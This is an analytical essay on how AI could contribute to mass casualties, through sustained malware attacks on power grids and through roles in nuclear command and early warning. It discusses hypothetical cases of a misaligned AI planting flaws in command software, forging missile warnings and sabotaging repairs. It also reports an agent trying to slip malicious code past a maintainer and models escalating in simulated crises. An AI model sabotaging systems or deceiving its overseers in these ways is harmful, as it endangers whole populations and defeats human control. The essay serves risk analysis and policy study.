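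On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines with a faulty software update. These were less than one percent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could monitor. Somebody had to repair each affected computer in person. Even so, 58 percent of the disrupted hospital services recovered within six hours, while about 8 percent were down for more than 48 hours.

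A deliberate attack takes longer to undo than a faulty update. Hospitals forced onto emergency procedures by an attack stay on them for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike incident. Tully and colleagues measured failed services, not deaths, so their study doesn't show whether anybody died because of the CrowdStrike update. Doctors can treat many patients with paper records for a day or a week, but they can't go months without drugs, oxygen or power.

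### An estimate from Puerto Rico

None of these failures lasted long enough to show what an outage of several months does to a population. Hurricane Maria, which destroyed most of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, is a better guide. Some homes had no power for almost a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that about 2,975 more people died over the following six months than would have otherwise, out of a population of 3.3 million. The same rate, 0.09 percent, across the world's 8.2 billion people would mean about 7 million deaths.

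The number of deaths in Puerto Rico is uncertain. A Harvard-led household survey gave a central estimate of 4,645 deaths for a shorter period, with a range from 793 to 8,498. Even the top of that range would scale up to only about 21 million deaths worldwide. Some of the people in these counts died because of the wind, the floods or the blocked roads rather than the outage.

But for a global outage, 7 million is almost certainly far too low. Puerto Rico received food, fuel, generators and repair crews from the mainland, and roughly 8 percent of its people left within five months. If every country lost power at once, nobody could send crews and people would have nowhere to go. Doubling the length of the outage would also more than double the harm. Households can live on stored food for a week and countries on stored grain for some months, but after that people need a new harvest, which depends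 on fuel, fertiliser and transport. The death rate in the second year could be many times that in the first month.

It is hard to say how many times higher than the Puerto Rican rate the death rate would be. Ten times that rate would kill about 70 million people worldwide, on the scale of the Second World War, and a hundred times would kill about 700 million. The rate would have to be a thousand times higher to kill 90 percent of humanity, and even that would leave far more people than the species needs to recover.

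### The claim that 90 percent of Americans would die

Campaigners for a better-protected grid often say that a year without electricity would kill up to 90 percent of Americans. The figure goes back to a July 2008 congressional hearing on electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth that can damage electrical equipment over a wide area. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, in which such an attack kills 90 percent of Americans within a year, and asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, who chaired a commission Congress had set up to study the threat, replied that the figure was in the correct range.

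Graham's reasoning was brief. He said that nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure of a country of 300 million, and that a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of that number. His figure was a guess, prompted by a work of fiction, about how many people the land could feed, although later repetitions can make it sound like the output of a model.

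The guess also depends on the whole country staying without power for a year, no useful help arriving from abroad, and the country supporting no more people than the 31 million it had in about 1860. The last assumption looks too pessimistic, because by 1930 the country had 123 million people, although only about one farm in ten had electricity. But those farmers had horses, hand tools and the skill to use them, and fewer of the people they fed lived in big cities. Even if the land could feed 100 million, a great many people might starve before anyone had reorganised farming and transport.

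Critics have mostly disputed the premise of a year-long national blackout. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the industry funds, concluded in 2019 that a high-altitude nuclear explosion could black out a region but would probably damage few large transformers. This finding doesn't apply directly to malware, which might damage different equipment and might do so deliberately. For extinction, it matters more that even if the claim is right, about 34 million people would survive in the United States, one of the countries that depend most on electricity. More than half a billion people elsewhere have no electricity today. A global collapse would hurt them too, through lost trade, medicine and food aid, but a blackout would change their daily lives much less.

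### An attack that does not let up

In each of these cases, recovery depended on something that a superintelligent attacker might take away. Iberia had neighbours with power, and Maersk had a surviving backup. The Ukrainian companies had crews who could reach the substations, and their attackers moved on. A superintelligence could prepare for years, strike thousands of utilities in the same hour and attack again after each repair. It could also attack the communications that repair crews rely on, the records of where spare parts are and the factories that make them. Permanently damaged equipment can take months or years to replace, as the advocacy group Resilient Societies pointed out in a petition for stricter rules. If the factories have no power either, the wait could be much longer.

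This also weakens one of the best protections, the variety of equipment in the world's power stations and waterworks. That variety helps partly because skilled people need a long time to study each plant. The attackers in the Ukrainian case needed months to learn three companies' systems, so a human team could never study every plant in the world. An AI might be able to assign a separate copy of itself to each one. Hundreds of agents shared their findings during the attack on Hugging Face, and a superintelligence could presumably run many more.

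More agents would not solve every problem, though. Some facts an attacker needs about a plant, such as which equipment the staff replaced last year and how a particular turbine behaves under strain, aren't on any network. If Stuxnet's target was Natanz, its creators apparently knew things about the equipment there that international inspectors did not. An AI could steal or deduce much of this information, but it would probably make mistakes, and it would have few chances to rehearse on real machinery without being detected.

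Malware would also have fewer targets as an attack went on, because it needs working computers. It can't do anything to a pump that has already lost power, or to a breaker that a crew has disconnected from its controller and is operating by hand. People who expected another attack would leave the network connections unplugged. The grid would work less well, perhaps supplying hospitals and waterworks for a few hours a day, but a remote attacker couldn't switch it off with software. The AI would meanwhile have to keep power flowing to its own data centres, which would show people where to look for it.

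Sabotaging the control systems of dams and chemical plants could also kill people directly, without a blackout. In 1984, an accidental gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. An AI that caused many such disasters at once might kill a very large number of people, but mostly those who lived near the plants or downstream of the dams.

People also lived without electricity for almost all of human history, and about a billion of them were doing so in 1800. Their example suggests that a population of hundreds of millions can survive with no grid at all, which is a good argument against extinction. It is a poor argument against catastrophe, because the farmers of 1800 did not have to feed 8.2 billion people or learn to farm during a famine, so their example gives no reason to expect that the other seven billion would survive.

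AI also helps defenders. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. In July 2026, an AI raised the alarm at Hugging Face. Defenders have some lasting advantages, since they can examine their own code openly and fix a flaw before anyone exploits it.

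Finding a software flaw is quicker than getting rid of it. Before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft had published a patch for the main flaw the malware exploited, but Crosignani and colleagues note that many firms reportedly put off updates for fear of disrupting their software. NotPetya could also spread from unpatched machines to patched ones. Industrial equipment often stays in service for decades, and a utility can't stop a power station every time a new patch comes out. Rushing out updates is also risky. The CrowdStrike failure began with a security update that went out to millions of machines at once. So it is unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. But defenders don't have to win everywhere to prevent extinction. One well-defended region that kept its power and factories could start supplying the others, as the mainland did for Puerto Rico.

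Martin reaches a similar judgement in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a survey of disasters that people might cause with very advanced AI. It includes a story in which a self-spreading virus causes failures across finance, health care and defence, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and essential services. Martin rates this general kind of breakdown as highly plausible but sees "no obvious path to existential catastrophe" in it, except through the spread of dangerous weapons. Martin acknowledges that the ratings rest on intuition, and they don't cover an AI that acts against its operators. Such an AI would be more persistent than a gang of hackers, but it would face the same difficulty in turning a breakdown into an existential catastrophe.

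Malware alone could plausibly kill millions of people. If a worldwide outage lasted through one or two harvests, hundreds of millions or even billions might die, although nobody has shown that an attacker could sustain an outage for that long. Even that outage would not wipe out the many villages that have their own wells, seed and animals. To kill the people there, an AI would need something that harms people directly, which is why malware that reached nuclear weapons would be a different kind of threat.

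## How an AI could gain or be given a part in nuclear launch

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none is known to let a computer decide when to fire them. An AI could still play a part in a launch if a government gave it one or if it broke into the systems that governments use. Unlike a power grid, those systems are designed to require several people to act in turn before a launch, so an attacker who controls the computers doesn't automatically control the weapons.

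### From the first sensor to the launch crew

The American procedure is the best documented. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later. Officers at a warning centre compare the satellite and radar data and report how confident they are that an attack is real. If it looks real, the military sets up a conference with the president, who hears the options and chooses. The president then proves his identity with a code, and the military sends a coded order to the crews, who check it against codes in their own safes before they launch.

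A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less. Once the officers have assessed the warning and convened the conference, the president may have less than ten minutes to decide. Arms Control Today (2018) describes those minutes as full of confusion and emotion.

| Step | What software already does | What a person must do |
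|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Detects heat and tracks objects | Operate the equipment |
| Assessment | Sorts signals and predicts where missiles will land | Judge whether the attack is real |
| Conference | Carries voice and data | Brief the leader on the options |
| Decision | Helps to prepare the briefing | Choose whether to launch, and at what |
| Authentication | Encrypts and transmits the order | Give and check the codes |
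| Execution | Stores targets and guides the missile | Validate the order and launch |

Countries differ in the human steps a launch requires. In the United States, the constitution and several statutes give the decision to the president alone, according to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) explains that the president doesn't have to consult anyone and that nobody can lawfully block the order. Wellerstein (2020) finds that practically every nuclear-armed state gives this authority to one leader, while the Union of Concerned Scientists considers some other countries' chains of command distinctly less risky. Both could be right, since a leader with sole authority to give the order might still need other officials to pass it on.

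Russia has the best-known system for launching nuclear weapons without its leaders. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, because it feared that an American first strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), Perimeter monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear attack. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to a lower-level officer operating the system. In most published accounts, leaders had to switch Perimeter on during a crisis, and the officer, once given authority, could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed.

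Perimeter automated the transfer of launch authority, which elsewhere requires a human act, but left the launch itself to a person. Britain relies on letters instead of a computer. Each of its missile submarines carries sealed instructions from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if the government has been destroyed.

### When a government puts AI in the chain

So far, governments have mainly used AI in nuclear operations to analyse sensor data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that US warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, although people still interpret the results. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. A Pentagon unit has since announced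 plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission.

An AI that analyses sensor data can't launch weapons, but it can influence what everyone later in the decision chain believes. It might pass on a false track by mistake, and a misaligned AI might do so on purpose. The possible damage depends on whether officers can still see the raw data and whether they look at it when the software reports high confidence.

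The next step would be decision support. Kimball reports that some advocates want AI to help commanders, including the president, select nuclear options. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on the American pledge to keep humans in control, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) profoundly wrong because AI will greatly improve early warning, but he insists that the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI is badly suited to that decision because an enemy could manipulate the data it receives, and because there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states from which it could learn. An enemy could also manipulate the data used for early warning, so keeping the decision with the president would not remove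 every danger.

An automatic response would be the most dangerous arrangement because no human would have to act. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China could shorten the time for launch decisions and so lead states to delegate them to AI. They doubt that every nuclear power would keep a promise not to do this, and suggest that automation might appeal most to a weaker state that was falling behind. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own "dead hand", an automated system for nuclear retaliation.

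An AI might also gain a part in nuclear launch without any government deciding to give it one. The United States is modernising its nuclear command systems, a process that *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) examines alongside the spread of AI. The new systems need a lot of software, and programmers increasingly use AI to write and check code. A misaligned model that worked on this software could leave a flaw in it to exploit later. The agent that tried to get malicious code past an open-source maintainer in July 2026 was attempting something similar against a much easier target.

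### When an AI breaks in

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, says hackers could attack warheads, the vehicles that deliver them, the technology that controls them and the sensors that detect an attack. NTI's *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022) states, "Nuclear weapons can be hacked." But a successful hack could do anything from breaking a display to causing a launch. An intruder could try to order a launch, forge a warning or cut communications, and some of these attacks would be much harder than others.

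Ordering a launch is probably the hardest way for an AI to cause one. The AI would need valid codes and a way to send them over networks that are separate from the internet. Greater intelligence is little help in guessing a random code, so the AI would have to steal it or persuade somebody to reveal it. Even then, many crews would have to accept an order that arrived without the crisis and alerts they would expect beforehand. Old technology has also helped protect some of these systems. Until 2019, the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a network that carries orders to missile crews. Newer equipment will be more reliable but may give an intruder more software to attack.

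A forged warning has to pass fewer checks than a forged launch order. An order must carry secret codes, but a warning only has to resemble the sensor data from a real missile, which a capable intruder could learn to imitate. Officers also have a strong reason to pass on a doubtful warning, because they may lose their country if they dismiss it and it turns out to be true, whereas nothing happens if a launch crew rejects a doubtful order. If the leader believes the warning, he will give a genuine order with genuine codes, so the intruder would not have to defeat authentication or fool the launch crews.

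The scientists whom NTI consulted about nuclear modernisation worried about this danger. NTI's report (2025), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, raises the concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient, because AI and other new technologies can undermine the information that person acts on.

Forging a warning would still be difficult. Satellites and radars measure different things, so an intruder would have to feed matching false data to both for several minutes. A leader who doubted the warning could also wait for the first explosion, since submarines at sea would survive to retaliate. Waiting is riskier for a country that has few submarines or believes an enemy can find them.

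Cutting communications might prevent a launch as easily as cause one, but during a crisis a sudden silence could look like the start of an attack. US and Chinese security experts warned in September 2026 that an AI interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other government was responsible (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). The United States has backups, including aircraft that can relay a president's orders to the forces. In Russia's Perimeter system, losing contact with the leadership is one of the conditions for handing over launch authority, but that alone should not be enough because the system also looks for signs of a nuclear attack.

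The RAND team that searched for an extinction scenario judged that present safeguards prevent an AI from causing nuclear use. According to the study, as quoted by The Sociable, this would change if an AI gained access to the critical systems or was given the power to make the decisions. The judgement looks sound for forged orders, which many people would have to accept. It is less secure for forged warnings, which require no access to the weapons and leave the decision to a human. There is little public evidence either way. The AI agents that broke into companies in 2026 mostly used exposed credentials and weak passwords, and no government has published a test of an AI against its nuclear networks.

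### What stopped three false alarms

Accidents have already produced false warnings, and three of them came close enough to the top of the chain to become famous.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command, NORAD, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, but the president was not on board. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and the alarm was over in about six minutes.

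On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm to his superiors before he could be certain. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected off high clouds probably caused the false alarm. The World Economic Forum (2018) recounts the incident in an article on an earlier RAND paper, whose premise was that computers could lead humans into devastating decisions without any killer robots.

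On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket off the coast of Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. It was a research rocket launched to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the message had not reached the radar crew. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who activated his nuclear briefcase. Within minutes the operators could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin came close to ordering a launch.

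An independent source of data ended the first alarm. The second ended mainly because Petrov found the attack implausible, and the third because the rocket's path became clear in time. A superintelligence forging a warning would know this history, so it could show hundreds of missiles instead of the five Petrov saw, keep them on course for their targets, and wait for a crisis in which an attack seemed likely. It would still have to deal with the independent sensors, so it is very important to keep them separate from one another.

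### The case for more AI in the warning system

Supporters of AI in early warning say that it could prevent such alarms. Agahi describes software that would compare the infrared signal of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and other software that would detect malfunctioning sensors. The infrared comparison might have identified the glare in 1983. In 1995, a program that combined intelligence from several sources could have matched the radar track with Norway's notice. It is harder to see how these programs would have helped in 1979, when the false data came from an exercise designed to look real. A forged warning would resemble the 1979 case, so software that catches accidents well may do much less against an intelligent attacker.

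Faster analysis could also give a leader more time to think. If software took two minutes off the assessment, the decision could take two minutes longer, a large gain when the whole period is under ten. That depends on the military leaving those minutes to the leader. Kimball worries that commanders will use the speed for a higher tempo of operations, with less human oversight. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, reports in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military has sought AI in order to act faster than its adversaries. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

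The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises the view of experts at a February 2026 roundtable that policymakers need to limit the risks of AI in nuclear command, but that AI tools could also help to reduce nuclear risk. The strongest case for using AI in warning systems is as an additional check, alongside separate sensors and officers who can overrule it. If AI replaces some of those officers, or if every sensor feeds into one model, an intruder who compromised that model could corrupt all the warning information at once.

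### Why a state might automate its threats on purpose

The uses of AI described so far are meant to inform a decision or to guarantee retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz identify a more aggressive reason to automate, which is to make nuclear threats more believable. A threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite retaliation in kind and break a strong norm against using the weapons at all. But if a computer would launch as soon as the other side crossed a certain line, the leader could no longer back down.

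Schwartz and Horowitz (*Out of the Loop*, 2025) tested whether automating a nuclear threat makes it more credible, using survey experiments on members of the British parliament and two samples of the British public. In their scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to Estonia's aid, including the United Kingdom. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and they were more willing to back down. Automation gave this advantage only in a limited set of circumstances, and Schwartz and Horowitz call automated nuclear systems incredibly dangerous.

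A survey can't show how a government would behave under nuclear threat. In a real crisis, the other side would also have to believe that the automatic system existed and that its owner had no secret way to switch it off, and a state that wanted the threat without the risk would have good reason to keep an off switch and lie about it. The experiments still matter for the extinction question because they show how a government could come to see removing the human as an advantage. A misaligned AI inside such a system, or an outside intruder who could forge its reports, could then trigger a launch by falsely reporting that somebody had crossed the line.

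### The rules in December 2026

No treaty forbids a state from letting an AI launch nuclear weapons. Instead there are national pledges, a few joint statements, an American statute and a UN General Assembly resolution. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements in favour of human control by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea.

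In 2022 the US government promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similarly worded pledge that year, and the Trump administration repeated the American pledge in May 2026. In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress also made it US policy that the use of AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's nuclear decisions. The section covers the execution of an order but not the information behind it. Russia made a looser promise at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where it said that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces.

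In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In ChinaTalk, Pranay Vaddi, then a senior arms control official at the White House, calls this statement a win but declines to call it an agreement. The statement is narrower than the American pledge, since it covers only the decision to use the weapons.

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 118 countries voted for the text, 9 voted against and 44 abstained, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that every nuclear-armed state either abstained or voted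 against. General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding.

The United States voted no, despite its own pledge. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the vote to the Trump administration's pursuit of dominance in AI and its hostility to global governance of the technology. A broader resolution on military AI won much more support, passing by 167 votes to 5, but United Nations records show that the United States and Russia were among the five.

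Talks between the United States and China produced more in 2026, though little of it is in writing. After their September summit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to pass on. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists keeping human judgement in control among the aims of the dialogue.

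After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. This goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. They repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable, according to Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit*. AI is not among the declaration's reported contents.

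Even a signed treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government could replace a human step with software without any outwardly visible change, and it would be unlikely to let a rival examine its command systems. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the US-China commitments lack enforcement and verification. Nuclear arms control has also weakened more broadly, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Still, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than agreements on either subject alone.

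The existing commitments mostly address the first route, in which a government hands a decision to a machine. They do little about the second, because they don't bind an AI that breaks into a warning system, and that AI may not be under any state's control. If a president ordered a launch because of a forged warning, the order would still comply with the 2024 statement, since a human would have made the decision. The Arms Control Association says the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions or guidelines for how AI may be used in nuclear operations.

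## How false information and machine advice could lead leaders to launch

A government can keep every nuclear weapon under human control and still start a war by mistake if the people in control believe something false. Their beliefs come only partly from satellites and radars. By the time a missile warning reaches a president, he has probably spent days reading intelligence reports, taking advice and watching the news, and has already formed an opinion about whether the other side means to attack. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* treats a "degraded information environment" as a separate route to nuclear war, in which leaders launch weapons they would have held back if they had understood the situation.

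An AI could mislead leaders deliberately or by mistake. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin, who works on security policy, argue in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that current systems are already dangerous enough to set one off (*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, 2026). They warn that AI could do this by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up spirals of escalation and overwhelming decision-makers with information during a crisis. RAND's researchers thought that an AI would need the aim of causing extinction to bring it about, but an ordinary error at a bad moment might be enough to cause a nuclear war.

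### Why a leader might believe a false warning

A US president warned of a nuclear attack has only a few minutes to decide whether to launch. The United States keeps about 400 missiles in fixed silos whose locations Russia and China know. If the warning is true and the president waits, he may lose those missiles before he can use them, so he has a reason to act on evidence he would reject if he had an hour to decide.

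How far he should trust a warning depends on how likely an attack seemed before it came. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system catches 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. On a quiet day, when the chance of a real attack is one in a million, Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating a probability on new evidence) puts the chance that an alarm is genuine at about 1 percent:

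P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.01

During a crisis in which the chance of an attack that day is one in 100, the same alarm from the same equipment is 99 percent likely to be genuine. False intelligence could therefore be dangerous without affecting the warning system. If it convinced a president that war was close, he would be much more likely to believe the next false alarm, whatever caused it.

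Too much information can mislead a leader as badly as too little. Nobody can read thousands of intercepted messages and satellite images in ten minutes, so leaders rely on summaries, which AI can produce very quickly. But a summary can hide what the leader most needs to know. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an essay that recalls the night in 2011 when Barack Obama asked his advisers whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. They gave different answers based on much the same data. If an AI had merged their views into a 63.7 percent probability, the number would have looked precise and concealed the disagreement. The essay also warns that American agencies will probably rely on the same underlying models. Several agencies might then make the same mistake, and a president could take their agreement as confirmation.

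Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, makes all this worse. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the computer of an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, trusted the computer and fired, killing both airmen in the jet. But people under such pressure also make mistakes when the machine is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes reported that an Iranian airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's own system had recorded it climbing, and they shot it down, killing 290 people.

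It is often hard to tell how much the machine contributed. In February 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, an American missile strike on a school killed more than 150 people. The military was using AI to select targets. Common Dreams' *Apologies to Caligula* cites a Bloomberg report that blamed excessive reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and a rush to identify some 1,000 targets. But former officials and other sources cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blame people, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* points to an analyst's note that others missed. These explanations are compatible, because people with a thousand targets to check and almost no time tend to accept the list as it is.

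Language models add to the problem because their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones. Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* describes an experiment in which non-specialists could not distinguish a chatbot's convincing but wrong physics answers from genuine expertise. Officers might also come to trust a system over years of calm and discover only in a crisis that it was unreliable. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to making AI safe for nuclear decisions.

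### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

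According to Ynetnews, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, which came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials examined the report more closely and discovered the error.

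This account relies on people whom CNN did not name. Four of them described the plan to intercept the ship. Two described the preparations for boarding, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, while 444.hu's *Az amerikai hadsereg majdnem háborúba keveredett Kínával* (2026) attributes the detail about the aircraft to another source. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one person's judgement. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered its questions. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* qualifies the lessons it draws with "if true". With four sources describing the plan, something like this probably happened, but it is less certain how close the military came to boarding the ship.

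The second use of AI may have done more damage than the first. Officers might well have questioned a chatbot's answer pasted into an email, but a report in the usual format looks as if analysts have already checked it. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information about which checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced a mistake. Officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce.

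Errors like this could become common because so many people now use the tools. The Pentagon says more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that one source said similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and that some officials complained that AI puts analysts under pressure to work faster. Shen Yi of Fudan University in Shanghai made much the same complaint in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

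Analysts have also made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such ingredients. The Chinese government was furious, but the dispute did not lead to fighting.

A boarding in the middle of a war could have gone worse, but a clash at sea is still several steps from a nuclear exchange. Somebody would have had to resist the boarding, China would have had to respond with force instead of a protest, and the fighting would have had to grow until one government feared for its survival or its nuclear arsenal. The two governments would probably have had hours or days to stop at each step, and they have stopped before. In 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the Chinese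 pilot. China held the 24 Americans on board for 11 days, but the two governments settled the matter with a letter. China has also promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first.

The ship incident is therefore better evidence of how a crisis might begin than of how a launch might. A human check also worked in this case, which fits AI Frontiers' view that AI is not going to start a nuclear war anytime soon. But these officials had time to recheck the report, while a president with a few minutes to decide would have to depend on someone else having already done so.

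### Lies told on purpose

A false story has already led a minister to issue a nuclear warning. In December 2016 a fake news website claimed that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The man it named had left the post months earlier. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was fictitious, and the matter ended there. A tweet is far less serious than a launch order, and Asif could not have launched anything by himself. Still, it is worrying that a senior official of a nuclear power reacted publicly to a false story that a phone call could have exposed.

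Deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos, images or recordings, can be harder to dismiss than a text-only story like that one. Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?* retells an analysis by Erin Dumbacher in Foreign Affairs. She recalls a fake 2022 video in which President Zelensky urged Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and one from 2023 in which President Putin announced full mobilisation. She fears that, in a more extreme case, a deepfake might convince the leader of a nuclear power that an enemy was about to strike first. She adds that Donald Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them.

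Neither video changed the course of the war in Ukraine. Zelensky could deny on camera that he had surrendered, and his denial was believable because he was plainly still fighting. A fake in which a leader ordered a nuclear attack would be harder to refute, since a leader who had really given that order would deny it too. But a president who saw such a video could also consult intelligence agencies, so a deepfake alone is unlikely to cause a launch. It would be more dangerous if other false evidence supported it.

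### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

If leaders come to rely on AI for advice in a crisis, its recommendations will matter as well as its factual accuracy. Futurism reports that experts such as Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies war games at Stanford University, fear officials will stumble into a nuclear conflict because flawed AI advice presents it as unavoidable. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon has no standing guidance on whether and how to integrate AI into nuclear command systems.

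Early experiments gave this fear some support. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

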